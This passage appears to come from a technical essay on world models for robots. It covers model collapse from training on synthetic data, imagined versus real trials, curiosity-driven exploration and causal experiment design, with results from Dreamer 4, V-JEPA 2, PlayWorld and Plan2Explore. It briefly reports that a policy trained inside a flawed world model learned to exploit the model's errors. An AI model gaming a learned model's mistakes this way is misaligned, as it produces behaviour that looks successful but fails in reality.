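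The phrase "training on its own rollouts" sometimes refers to a different procedure that works well. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. During training, this model receives its own predictions as inputs, but the resulting sequence is scored against what the robot actually did. The study held out each of ten recorded episodes in turn. On every held-out episode, this method had a lower error than ordinary one-step training over the long prediction horizon chosen in advance, though on short windows it was worse at predicting a single step. The rollouts train the model on inputs that contain its own errors, and the corrections all come from recorded data. The study covers one robot with one gait.

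### Models trained on their own output

Language and image models increasingly train on text and images from the internet, some of which earlier models produced. In 2023, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term model collapse for the decline that results from training on model output. Rare outcomes disappear first, and the model's output eventually becomes narrow and repetitive.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that collapse is certain in a simple case. Each model estimates the probability of every possible next word from how often it appears in the training data. It then generates $n$ new examples, and the next model trains only on those. The same mathematics applies to a world model that estimates how often a push has each result.

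Take the push on which the arm's rubber tip slips half the time, so that the block moves either 4 or 8 centimetres. A model trained on real pushes will put the chance of a slip near one half. A hundred imagined pushes might include 54 slips, so the next model puts the chance at 0.54, and the one after that drifts again from there. Sooner or later every imagined push in a batch has the same result. From then on no model in the chain can produce the other result, because none has an example of it. Seddik and colleagues give the average rate of decline:

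$$1 - S_m = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m (1 - S_0)$$

Here $1-S_m$ is the average chance that two predictions from generation $m$ will differ. With $n=100$, it falls from 0.50 to about 0.18 after 100 generations. They also proved that the chance of ending up predicting only a particular result equals that result's original probability. Likewise, the agent that counted imagined pushes became certain of A or B with the probabilities it had started from. In the language-model case, the lost randomness was real, and the data had recorded it correctly.

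Larger batches of imagined data slow the growth in a model's error but do not reduce the error below its starting value. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyze a model that estimates an average. Suppose it starts with ten real pushes and the noise has a variance of 1, so its expected squared error is 0.1. Nine rounds of retraining, each on ten imagined pushes from the previous model, raise the error to 1.0. If the batch size doubles every round, the error never goes above 0.2. With infinitely large batches, it stays at 0.1, the same as with the ten real pushes alone.

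A single run can land closer to the truth by luck, and Xu and colleagues calculate how often this happens. But without an outside check, the agent cannot distinguish the lucky runs from the others.

Keeping the real data helps prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that replacing the original data with new synthetic data in each generation tended to cause collapse, while adding the synthetic data to the original avoided it across a range of model sizes and architectures. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in clean data reduces collapse for linear models, kernel methods, softmax classifiers and several other model classes.

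Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. Seddik and colleagues concluded that training should use considerably less synthetic data than real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and suggests that models may need fresh real data in every round. *Context Collapse* (2026), however, reports the criticism that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. Seddik and colleagues also describe training only on synthetic data as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

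This dispute matters less for a curious agent than it might seem, because avoiding collapse only preserves what the agent already knows. An agent that keeps all its records of pushing the light end will remember how that end behaves, but mixing its data well won't teach it how the heavy end behaves.

### Consequences the agent has not worked out

The data-processing inequality seems to prove too much. By the same reasoning, a mathematician learns nothing from a proof, since the axioms already contained the theorem. Finzi and colleagues argue that the standard theory gives such answers because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who sees every consequence of the data immediately. Real learners don't, so they can learn something new from computation.

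One experiment trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The models were given a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row produced by applying a rule 48 times. Under rule 15, they quickly learned to predict the result. Under rule 30, they made no progress, because the result looks random to any learner without the computing power to follow the rule through. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly as they picked up more structure. All three rules are equally short, and each completely determines the final row from the first. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore gain no information from the final rows beyond the rule and the first row, yet the models trained on rule 54 learned a great deal from them.

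The claim that imagination cannot settle a disagreement applies only when the existing data don't determine the answer. Suppose the agent has recorded how far the block turned when the arm pushed each end, and a physicist could calculate from these records what a push in the middle would do. The five predictors might still disagree about the middle because their training hasn't found the rule. More computation could then bring them to the correct answer without another push. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) uses "planning" for extra computation that improves predictions or decisions without new data, and reserves "learning" for updates that depend on new experience.

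By contrast, models A and B fit the records equally well, so a block that behaves like either one could have produced the data. Any calculation from the data would give the same answer for both blocks, and that answer would be wrong for one of them. In general, computation can settle a disagreement if the recorded data already rule out all but one of the answers. If two environments could have produced the same records but would respond differently to the push, the agent has to make the push to find out which one it is in.

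An agent with limited computing power often can't tell whether the answer is missing from its data or just hard to extract, because the ensemble's disagreement looks the same in both cases. In practice this may favour doing the push in the real world, which gives the answer either way and might well take less time than the calculation.

A model's wrong predictions can also be useful if the agent tests them. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, a model might predict a shortcut that doesn't exist. If the agent treats the imagined shortcut as experience, the error can spread to its policy. But if it uses the prediction to choose a real action, it goes to where the shortcut should be and collects the data that corrects the model.

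### When the agent has the exact rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without using any human games. Finzi and colleagues treat it as a central example because almost all of its chess knowledge appears to have come from computation. If simulation was enough for chess, it might also be enough for a block.

The information in this case came from the rules of chess, which programmers gave AlphaZero in full. The rules determine the result of every legal move, and they are true by agreement, so nobody has to check them against observations. In the terms of the inequality, an experiment could not reduce uncertainty about $W$ because none is left. AlphaZero still had to compute the consequences of the rules. When it simulated a move, it used the exact rules to calculate the next position, so the simulation could not be wrong about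 chess in the way that a learned world model can be wrong about a block.

Even in chess, self-play can discover only what follows from the rules, such as a strong reply to an opening. To predict which opening a particular opponent will choose, the program would have to learn that opponent's habits from their games.

An engineer could likewise give the robot the laws of mechanics, which would remove a lot of uncertainty. The robot would no longer need experiments to learn that a block with its weight at one end tends to pivot. But the laws' predictions depend on quantities such as the friction of this table and the position of the lead in this block, so two blocks can respond differently to the same push. Somebody has to measure those quantities, either directly or by pushing the block and inferring them from the result.

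Finzi and colleagues raise a more ambitious version of the objection. If a large enough computer could in principle simulate the processes that produce natural data, simulated data could replace all of it. But the simulation would need the correct laws and the correct starting state, and for a physical table these come from past measurements. An agent that had both would be in the same position as AlphaZero. It would have no disagreement about the block to settle, so curiosity would give it no reason to push the block.

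### When a large pretrained model already knows

A robot's world model could build on a large model already trained on text and video from the internet, including many examples of objects being pushed, dropped and weighed. Such a model might correctly predict, before the arm moves, that the block will pivot.

Here the information came from other people's real trials. Somebody pushed the objects in the videos, and the physics textbooks summarize several centuries of experiments. The pretrained model retains some information about those outcomes, and a rollout can apply it to the block. The robot then needs fewer trials of its own, which is consistent with the data-processing inequality as long as $X$ includes the pretraining data.

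*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) argues for training a model on existing data first and then on the results of its own actions. In the first stage, the model learns the structure of a task, such as the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, which takes a lot of data. It may also pick up the kind of self-delusions that Ortega and colleagues describe. The second stage can remove these, and needs comparatively little data because the model has already learned the structure.

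In the two-model example, pretraining changes the agent's starting belief. If it raises the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.9, a real push is worth about 0.16 bits instead of 0.40, because the agent has less left to learn. If A is correct, about two real pushes will bring the odds to 99 to 1, half as many as without pretraining.

If this particular block behaves like B, the head start slows the agent down. The agent starts at odds of 9 to 1 against B and will need about five real pushes to reach 99 to 1 for B, compared with between three and four from even odds. Imagined pushes would not reveal the problem. If the agent counted them as evidence, they would make it certain of A nine times out of ten.

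## Which real actions remain unavoidable

An agent has to try an action in the real world when two environments could have produced the same records but would respond differently to that action. Most questions about a wooden block don't meet this condition, because known laws, a trustworthy simulator or recorded data can already answer them. Only questions that none of these sources can answer need a real trial.

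### Laws and simulators

Known laws are enough to answer the most general questions. The arm doesn't need to drop the block to learn that it will fall, just as AlphaZero didn't need to test the rules of chess.

A simulator can answer more specific questions, but only after somebody has compared it with the real system, which takes real trials. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trained a video model to simulate a robot's table and used it to predict how often 18 control policies would succeed at tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl. Checking these predictions took 360 real trials, 20 for each policy, on the physical robot. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.88, which is good evidence for using the model to judge a nineteenth policy with the same objects on the same table, but much weaker evidence for using it on a different table.

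### Actions that other people have taken

Recorded data can answer many of the remaining questions. It consists of real actions too, but the agent didn't have to take them.

Dreamer 4 is an agent that learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing it. Finding diamonds takes an experienced player about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The previous version, Dreamer 3, learned by playing, and every agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023). In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) instead trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from human contractors. The agent learned a world model from the recordings, learned to imitate the players, and then improved its policy in imagined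 rollouts that started from recorded moments.

Hafner and colleagues then tested it in the actual game, in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them and made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29%. Before the training in imagination, the same agent had made the pickaxe in 17% of episodes and had never found a diamond. So imagination got more out of the recordings than imitation did. But the recordings themselves represent more than a year of full-time work for one person. Dreamer 4 avoided playing the game during training because people had already played it for longer than Dreamer 3 had. (The two agents aren't strictly comparable, since Dreamer 3 used smaller images and simplified crafting commands.)

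Only some of the recordings had to include the player's commands. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but only 100 hours of the commands, the model's predictions achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that the full set of commands brought on two measures of image quality. With only 10 hours of commands, they achieved 53% and 75%. The model could learn most of what it needed, namely how the game looks and behaves, from video alone.

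This matters for robots because there is far more video of the world than of any particular robot. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by having it fill in hidden parts of each clip. The model could then predict how a scene might continue, but not how a robot's commands would change it. For that, they trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, that people controlled remotely. The recordings included both failures and successes.

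Assran and colleagues then used the model to control Franka arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. The model received a picture of the goal and predicted the results of many sequences of movements. The arm carried out the first movement of the best sequence, the camera took a new picture, and the model planned again. In three tests of reaching for a target, the arm came within 4 centimetres of it. The model needed no training data from the new laboratories, but it still used the real outcome of every movement to plan the next one. Assran and colleagues also limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, because larger ones were unusual in the training data.

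Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft without robot data. In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on 180 hours of robot recordings, and people could then steer a robot simulated by the model to pick up objects or flip over a bowl. That experiment tested only the model's predictions, so it doesn't show how well the model would control a physical arm.

### Searching the records first

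When a world model is uncertain about something, the answer may already be in recordings it hasn't trained on. In *ConfAL-WM*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a world model's confidence to choose which recordings to train it on next. The model had learned from recordings of one robot and had to adapt to a different robot with new tasks and scenes. They chose from 24,992 episodes from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark covering 50 tasks.

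They first adapted the model using 6,248 of these episodes. They also trained a small additional network to estimate how likely each patch of each predicted frame was to be accurate. They then selected 7,298 of a further 18,244 episodes, taking more from tasks where the model was less confident and choosing at random within each task. Training on this selection worked better than training on a random selection on all nine measures, including image quality and the accuracy of the robot's predicted path. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the figures for random selection seem to come from a single run, while those for confidence-based selection are averages of three.

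This required no new robot actions because the pool already contained the outcomes. Liu and colleagues could even calculate the model's actual error on each episode before choosing, which a curious agent can't do for an action it hasn't taken. (Selecting the episodes with the largest errors worked less well than selecting by confidence on eight of the nine measures.) If the pool had contained no recordings of some task, low confidence might have revealed the gap, but filling it would have required new episodes.

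### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Hafner and colleagues found that a Minecraft model trained without any recordings of the Nether, a region full of lava and red blocks, made poor predictions when it started from an image of that region. Training on videos of the Nether fixed most of the problem, even without the players' commands, but someone still had to go there to record the videos.

Robot recordings often contain few failures because people who demonstrate a task usually succeed at it. A model trained on these recordings may therefore predict success too often. Dreamer 4's training guards against this. Half of its data consisted of clips in which the player completed a task, and Hafner and colleagues used those clips to teach the agent how to act but not to teach the world model what happens next.

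Yin and colleagues tried to fill the gap by letting a robot play. In their system, called PlayWorld, one model receives a picture of the table and writes a short instruction, such as stacking one block on another. A second model tries to carry it out by moving the robot's arm. The system varies the wording because unfamiliar verbs and descriptions make the arm behave less predictably. This produces slips, collisions and missed grasps that a person demonstrating the task would avoid. Limits on the joints prevent drastic motions, and if an object gets too close to the edge of the workspace, the next instruction is to bring it back. The robot could play for up to eight hours without supervision, including overnight.

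Yin and colleagues tested whether play was worth recording by training several video models that all started from the same public robot dataset. One trained on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of human play, in which a person steered the arm and handled the objects freely. The others trained on six or 30 hours of robot play. The objects included a bowl, a carrot, a toy polar bear, blocks and a towel.

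Each model then had to predict what happened in more than 500 clips of real robot behaviour, given the arm's actual movements. The table shows the perceptual error, a measure of how different the predicted images look from the real ones, so lower is better:

| Event in the clip | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
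| Success | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Slide | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Slip | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Deformation | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Six hours of robot play gave an error 18% lower than six hours of human demonstrations on missed grasps and 14% lower on slides, but only 2% lower on successes. We would expect this if the main problem with demonstrations is that they contain few failures. But on PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel comparison where higher is better, robot play scored slightly worse than demonstrations on collisions, at 24.61 against 24.67.

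Recording more demonstrations would probably not have closed the gap. Yin and colleagues found that extra demonstrations brought only marginal gains, while the model trained on robot play kept improving with up to 30 hours of play. They improved it further on most events, using the same recordings, by training first on common movements and gradually adding more of the rare ones.

The missing failures also made the models less useful for training policies. Models trained on human demonstrations most often erred by predicting successes that didn't happen. When Yin and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error inside such a model, the policy learned to exploit these errors, and its success rate on the real robot fell. Training a policy inside the PlayWorld model improved real-world success rates by up to 65%.

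Variety alone doesn't explain these results. The model trained on human play gave the worst estimates of how well other policies would perform, even though people had handled the objects freely. Yin and colleagues suggest that the human play was too unlike what the policies do.

### Why the PlayWorld robot isn't curious

PlayWorld gives the robot varied instructions instead of using curiosity to seek out whatever the video model is most uncertain about. Yin and colleagues call the curiosity approach ideal in theory, but found it difficult to make reliable on hardware. The uncertainty estimates come from a model that changes as new data arrives, so they can be unstable as a reward while the arm is moving. The model would also need frequent updates, and training the full PlayWorld model took two days on eight high-end GPUs. The reward can also drift over time, which makes the robot harder to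 monitor and keep safe. Varied instructions avoid these problems because they don't depend on the video model.

Their experience shows that curiosity is awkward to run on hardware, but they give no measurements for a curious version of the robot, so there is no evidence here that it collects worse data. They also acknowledge that play produces many redundant recordings, and suggest that a future system could prioritize uncertain or rare interactions.

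Constant updates are much less of a problem in a simulator. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) tested a curious agent called DySCOVER, which kept updating its models while it controlled ten simulated robots in parallel. It earned reward for images that it couldn't reconstruct well and for movements whose results it had predicted badly. After 10 million steps, its vision model's error was 32% lower than that of a model trained on random movements, and 14.5% lower than that of a model trained by an agent that sought only unfamiliar images.

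A physical arm would take about 139 hours to complete 10 million steps at the 20 steps a second assumed earlier. DySCOVER also calculates its reward only after the agent has acted, so the agent can't use imagination to decide which movements are worth making.

### When recordings can't separate cause from correlation

A recording may contain plenty of examples of an action and still not reveal what the action does. Suppose people have recorded thousands of attempts to lift blocks with the arm, half of them with heavy blocks. The operators can feel that a block is heavy, and grip hard on 90% of the heavy blocks but only 10% of the light ones. The recordings include the grip but not the weight. The table shows how often a block slips:

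| | Soft grip | Hard grip |
|---|---|---|
| Light blocks | 10% | 5% |
| Heavy blocks | 40% | 20% |
| All blocks, as recorded | 13% | 18.5% |
| All blocks, if a coin toss decides the grip | 25% | 12.5% |

A hard grip halves every block's risk of slipping. But in the recordings, slips are more common with hard grips, because the operators used them mostly on heavy blocks, which slip more often. An agent that concluded that hard grips cause slips would loosen its grip and drop more blocks.

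If the recordings had included the weights, the agent could have compared blocks of similar weight and found the right answer without a new action. Without the weights, more recordings of the same kind won't help, because the same data could have come from a world where a hard grip does cause slips.

The agent can settle the question by choosing its grip at random, so that the grip no longer depends on the weight. If an earlier robot already chose its grips at random, the agent can use that robot's recordings instead. This is another advantage of robot play over demonstrations, at least where the robot's choices don't depend on things the recordings leave out.

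### Eight variables, four experiments

An agent might have to work out the causal relations among many quantities, such as grip force, arm speed, motor current and tip temperature. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many experiments this takes. In each experiment, the agent sets some of the variables at random, independently of one another, and observes the rest. If it can randomize as many variables at once as it likes, then for $N$ variables it needs at most

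$$\lfloor \log_2 N \rfloor + 1$$

experiments, and in the worst case it can't manage with fewer. The brackets mean rounding down. For $N=8$ this gives four experiments.

The proof works with one pair of variables at a time. If the agent randomizes grip force and observes motor current, it can find out whether grip force directly affects motor current. If it finds no such effect, either motor current affects grip force or there is no direct link. To find out which, the agent can randomize motor current and observe grip force, or randomize neither and check whether they are still related. Randomizing both in the same experiment gives no information about the link between them.

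Eight variables make 28 pairs. The agent can cover them all by repeatedly dividing the variables in half:

| Experiment | Variables that the agent randomizes | Pairs in which it randomizes just one for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 16 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 |
| 4 | none | 0 |

After three experiments, the agent has randomized exactly one member of every pair at least once. But it randomized variable 8 in all three, so if variable 3 didn't respond to variable 8, the agent still doesn't know whether variable 3 affects variable 8 or has no direct link to it. The fourth experiment, in which the agent only observes, settles this for all seven pairs that include variable 8. If there were only seven variables, three experiments would be enough.

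An agent that can randomize only one variable at a time needs seven experiments for eight variables in the worst case, and one that can randomize two at a time needs five. So most of the reduction in experiments comes from randomizing several variables at once. Passive observation can serve as one of the four experiments, and suitable recordings might already provide that data, but in the worst case the other three require someone to intervene.

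These numbers apply only if there are no hidden common causes, such as the unrecorded weight in the grip example, and no feedback loops. Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that $2\log_2 N$ experiments are enough when there are hidden causes, or six for eight variables. They also assume that each experiment provides enough data to determine perfectly which variables are related, so a single experiment might consist of hundreds of pushes. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of experiments. For example, an agent that already knows the lamp above the table can't affect the arm's speed has one fewer possibility to rule out.

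### The particular block, arm and table

General knowledge about objects can improve predictions about objects the robot has never handled. Yin and colleagues tested PlayWorld on unfamiliar fruit and blocks after training it with a growing range of other objects. Its perceptual error fell from 0.099 to 0.071 for the fruit and from 0.098 to 0.064 for the blocks. At least two thirds of each improvement came from the first third of the training objects, because events such as slipping are similar for many objects.

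If a block with a lead weight inside looks just like one without, data on other objects can't show which of the two is on the table. Somebody has to push the block, weigh it or look up a record of how it was made.

A robot may also need real movements to learn about its own body. Two arms of the same model may have different amounts of play in their joints, and moving a camera changes how the same movement looks. Zarifis and colleagues started DySCOVER in a scene without objects, so that every change in the image came from the robot's own motion. The agent could then learn how its commands moved its body before predicting how its body moved other things. A physical robot in a new workplace could similarly make a few movements in empty space before it touches anything.

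### Conditions that have changed

Accurate records can go out of date. In the earlier example, a hundred recorded pushes established that the arm's rubber tip slipped half the time. If the rubber has since worn smooth, those records no longer describe the tip accurately. They contain no evidence of the change because they were all made before it happened.

A few repeated pushes can be enough to detect a change in how often the tip slips. If it slips on nine out of ten new pushes, the old rate of 50% is hard to believe, because at that rate nine or more slips in ten would happen only about 1% of the time. But a curious agent may never make these pushes, because its predictors already give similar predictions for them. Someone has to schedule repeat tests separately, or the agent has to detect during other tasks that its predictions have started to fail.

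The ConfAL-WM results show how badly a world model can predict after a large change. Before Liu and colleagues adapted their model, it scored between 0.0001 and 0.0007, on a scale from 0 to 1, on three measures of how well it predicted the robot's path. After training on 6,248 episodes from the new setting, it scored between 0.07 and 0.14. The robot, tasks and scenes all changed at once, so these results can't show how much a smaller change, such as a worn tip, would matter.

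### People and other agents

A person's response to a robot depends partly on what that person knows and expects. Suppose someone across the table likes to straighten the block between the robot's pushes. Recordings of other people working beside a slow arm can help predict roughly when this person will reach in. They aren't enough to predict how this person will react to a faster arm, because a cautious person and an impatient person could have behaved identically beside the slow arm.

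Experiments with people are also harder to repeat than experiments with blocks, because one trial can change how a person behaves in the next. A block will respond to the tenth push much as it did to the first, but a person whom the arm has startled may keep their hands away afterward. The agent could ask the person what they would do, which is often easier and safer than moving the arm to find out. But asking is also a real action whose result the agent has to observe, and people don't always do what they say they will.

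Other programs can be easier to learn about. If the agent has an exact copy of another robot's control program, it can run the copy and observe its responses without involving the other robot. If the original program keeps learning, however, the copy goes out of date, just as the records of the rubber tip do.

### Disagreements that affect no decision

An agent doesn't have to resolve every disagreement that only a real trial could settle. Suppose its task is to move the block into a painted square. Models A and B from the earlier example disagree about a push at an untested spot, which succeeds with probability 0.9 if A is correct and 0.2 if B is correct. A push at a familiar spot succeeds with probability 0.95 under both models, so the agent should use the familiar spot whichever model is correct. A test push at the other spot would provide 0.40 bits of information, but it wouldn't improve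 the agent's chance of success.

Now suppose the familiar push works only 60% of the time. Without a test, the familiar spot is still the better choice, since the agent gives the untested one a 55% chance. But if a test push at the untested spot succeeds, the agent's belief in A rises to 0.82, and its estimate for that spot rises to 77%. It should then switch. If the test fails, it should stay with the familiar spot. Its average chance of success is therefore

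$$0.55 \times 0.77 + 0.45 \times 0.60 \approx 0.69$$

The test raises the chance of success from 60% to about 69%. It provides the same 0.40 bits of information as before, but this time the result could change what the agent does. Whether the improvement justifies the test depends on the resources a test push uses.

A world model can also leave out some details from the start. Assran and colleagues designed V-JEPA 2 to predict things like the path of a moving object and ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field. This saves effort on details that rarely affect a decision, though some unpredictable events, such as a slipping gripper, matter a great deal.

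An agent like Plan2Explore can't apply the test of relevance directly, because it explores before it has a task. A disagreement about how the block rolls may seem unimportant until someone asks the robot to roll it. Yin and colleagues addressed this by having the robot play in ways that resemble common robot tasks. An agent without a task could do the same, and leave the other disagreements unresolved until a task depends on them.

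## How far imagination reduces the number of real trials

A world model can reduce the need for real trials in three ways, which published figures often combine. It can help the agent choose more informative trials. It can train a policy in imagination on data the agent already has, so the policy needs less real-world practice. It can also prepare a large batch of exploration in advance, so engineers install new policies on the robot less often.

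Imagined exploration contributes only the better choice of trials. Training in imagination also works with recordings that no curious agent collected, as Dreamer 4 showed in Minecraft. Installing fewer policies reduces retraining and supervision, but the robot may take just as many actions.

### What a good choice can save

Suppose a lead weight is hidden in one of 16 equal segments of the block. The arm can push at any of the 15 boundaries between segments, and the block turns one way if the weight is to the left of the push and the other way if it is to the right. An agent that plans pushes at the middle, then at the middle of the half that remains, and so on, and finds the weight in four pushes. An agent that picks boundaries at random needs about 22 on average, because it has to hit the boundaries on both sides of the weight by luck. Both agents learn from each push in the same way, so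 the difference comes entirely from how they choose where to push.

The saving can be far larger when the informative trial comes at the end of a long sequence. For example, suppose a puzzle box has two buttons, opens after 20 correct presses in a row, and resets after any wrong one. Random pressing opens it about once in a million attempts ($2^{20}$). An agent that remembers what happened and plans needs at most 21 attempts, because each time it can repeat the presses it knows and try a button at the next step, learning the right one for that step even if it fails.

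### Trials that planning cannot remove

No strategy can guarantee finding the weight in fewer than four pushes. The 16 equally likely positions amount to 4 bits of uncertainty, and each push provides at most 1 bit because it has two possible outcomes. If the block turned the wrong way in 10% of pushes, each push would provide at most 0.53 bits, and the agent would need about eight pushes even with perfect choices.

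Measuring a probability takes many more trials. The agent needed only about four pushes to tell models A and B apart because it already knew that the chance of a slide was either 0.9 or 0.2. Suppose instead that the chance could be anything, and the agent wants to estimate it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its true value, gives a number of trials that is always enough:

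$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 740$$

This is a worst-case guarantee, so the agent can sometimes manage with fewer pushes. An arm whose tip slips half the time needs about 385, and one whose tip slips 5% of the time needs about 75. But planning can't remove the need to repeat pushes, because every push of the same kind has the same odds of slipping. Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many pushes.

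An agent that explores before it has a task faces a larger version of this problem. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied how many episodes an agent needs if it must afterwards be able to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $\varepsilon$ the permitted shortfall in total reward. In the worst case, the number of episodes grows at least in proportion to

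$$\frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The number of states is squared because the agent has to try $A$ actions in each of $S$ states and, for each combination, learn the odds of up to $S$ possible next states. Doubling the number of actions doubles the minimum, while doubling the number of states or halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. The minimum applies to every exploration strategy, including one that plans perfectly.

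The bound describes the worst case, an environment where experience in one state gives no information about any other. A world model that generalizes may need far fewer episodes, so the bound shows how the difficulty grows, but not how many pushes a particular table requires.

### Plan2Explore and random data

In the main Plan2Explore experiment, each agent explored without a task for a million steps (1,000 episodes), then had 150,000 steps with task rewards. Each action lasted two steps, so the agent made half as many decisions as steps. Sekar and colleagues tested eight simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum and making a cheetah-like body run. The maximum score on each task is about 1,000.

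| How the agent explored | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 644 |
| Prediction error, planned in imagination | 538 |
| Disagreement, looking one step ahead | 259 |
| Model-Based Active Exploration, adapted to images | 210 |
| Random actions | 155 |
| Dreamer, with task rewards from the start | 700 |

All the agents used the same type of world model with the same settings, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of choosing. But each agent also collected its own data in the last 150,000 steps, and a good start could have helped it collect better data then. Each result is an average of only three runs.

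The agent in the third row also used disagreement, but it could only plan to reach states one step from those it had recorded. Its low score is the study's best evidence for planning over many imagined steps. For the agent in the second row, Sekar and colleagues trained another network to predict the agent's errors, which let it seek them in imagination. It scored much closer to Plan2Explore than the one-step agent did. Planning ahead therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the agent sought error or disagreement, at least in simulations with little randomness to trap it.

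More random data didn't close the gap. In a separate test, each agent explored for 3.5 million steps and then attempted the tasks without practice. The random agent averaged about 218 on the same eight tasks and below 20 on three of them. Plan2Explore had already reached 644 with a third of the experience, though it had some practice on each task.

However, random actions did better than Plan2Explore on four of the 20 tasks in that longer test. One was balancing a pole, and the other three involved turning an object with a finger. On the hardest finger task, random exploration scored 464 and Plan2Explore 271. Random movements probably hit the object often enough for the agent to learn how it turns, and the pole starts almost upright, so the agent doesn't need a plan to reach the relevant states.

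### Comparing 24 kinds of curiosity

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. They tested 24 exploration rewards and a random control in versions of Dreamer, keeping most of the rest of the system constant. They blocked each reward from changing the world model directly, so it could affect the model only through the data the agent collected.

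Agents explored for a million steps, then had to solve 25 simulated control tasks with policies trained entirely in imagination. For these tasks, they received measurements of the body's joints instead of images. Several matched an agent trained with task rewards. In Craftax, a simplified game similar to Minecraft, the agents explored for five million steps, and the best reached only 51% of the task-trained agent's score. Many methods that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks did no better than random exploration in Craftax.

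The methods fell into three families. Curiosity methods reward prediction error or uncertainty, entropy methods reward visits to rarely seen states, and competency methods reward behaviour with distinguishable results. Curiosity did best overall, but elaborate versions often did no better than simple ones. Keller and colleagues measured how much each method improved an agent's score compared with learning the task from scratch, on a scale where 100 is the score of a fully trained agent. Plain prediction error added an average of 17.7 points across nine settings, and disagreement added 19.8.

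A method called Never Give Up added 23.8 points. It rewards states that are both unfamiliar over the agent's whole history and different from those earlier in the same episode. This may help in a game like Craftax, where the agent must collect one material before it can make the next tool.

Curiosity still left large gaps in what the models could do. After a million steps in a simulated kitchen, none of the 24 methods produced a model that could be used to open the hinged cabinet, and only one had any success with the bottom burner.

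### Giving different data to the same learner

The clearest way to test how much the choice of trials matters is to give the same learning program data that different agents collected. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026) did this in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* with a system called OHCAM, which learns rules about the effects of whole actions. For example, wiping a plate cleans it if the sponge is clean but makes it dirtier if the sponge is dirty. If there is a can on the plate, wiping also knocks the can off.

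OHCAM keeps a set of possible rules and a probability for each. It uses these probabilities to sample a complete set of rules, simulates a sequence of actions under those rules, and adds up the expected information gain at each step, giving less weight to later steps it might not reach. It repeats this many times and carries out only the first action of the best sequence. Then it updates the probabilities and plans again.

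In simulation, OHCAM learned far better from 100 actions it chose itself than from 100 random ones. Its own data also worked about as well as demonstrations from a planner that already knew the correct rules. Other learning programs also improved when Jewett and colleagues gave them OHCAM's data instead of random data, so the data was probably not useful only to OHCAM.

OHCAM also ran on a physical Kinova arm, taking 250 actions in a task with magnetic blocks that stick together and 250 in a plate-cleaning task. The resulting models solved all 15 evaluation tasks, while a model that ignored the circumstances of each action solved 20% of the block tasks and 40% of the plate tasks. Every learner used the data that OHCAM had collected, so there was no comparison with random action choice. The experiment therefore shows that 250 real actions can be enough, but it doesn't measure how many more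 a random explorer would have needed.

Comparing these 250 actions directly with Plan2Explore's million steps would also be misleading, because much of the difference comes from prior knowledge that engineers built into OHCAM. Each OHCAM action is a complete skill, such as wiping a plate, that they had already programmed. They had also given OHCAM a vocabulary of properties and relations, such as whether one object is on another. Plan2Explore started from pixels and had to learn what its motor commands did.

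### Choosing trials that separate the unknowns

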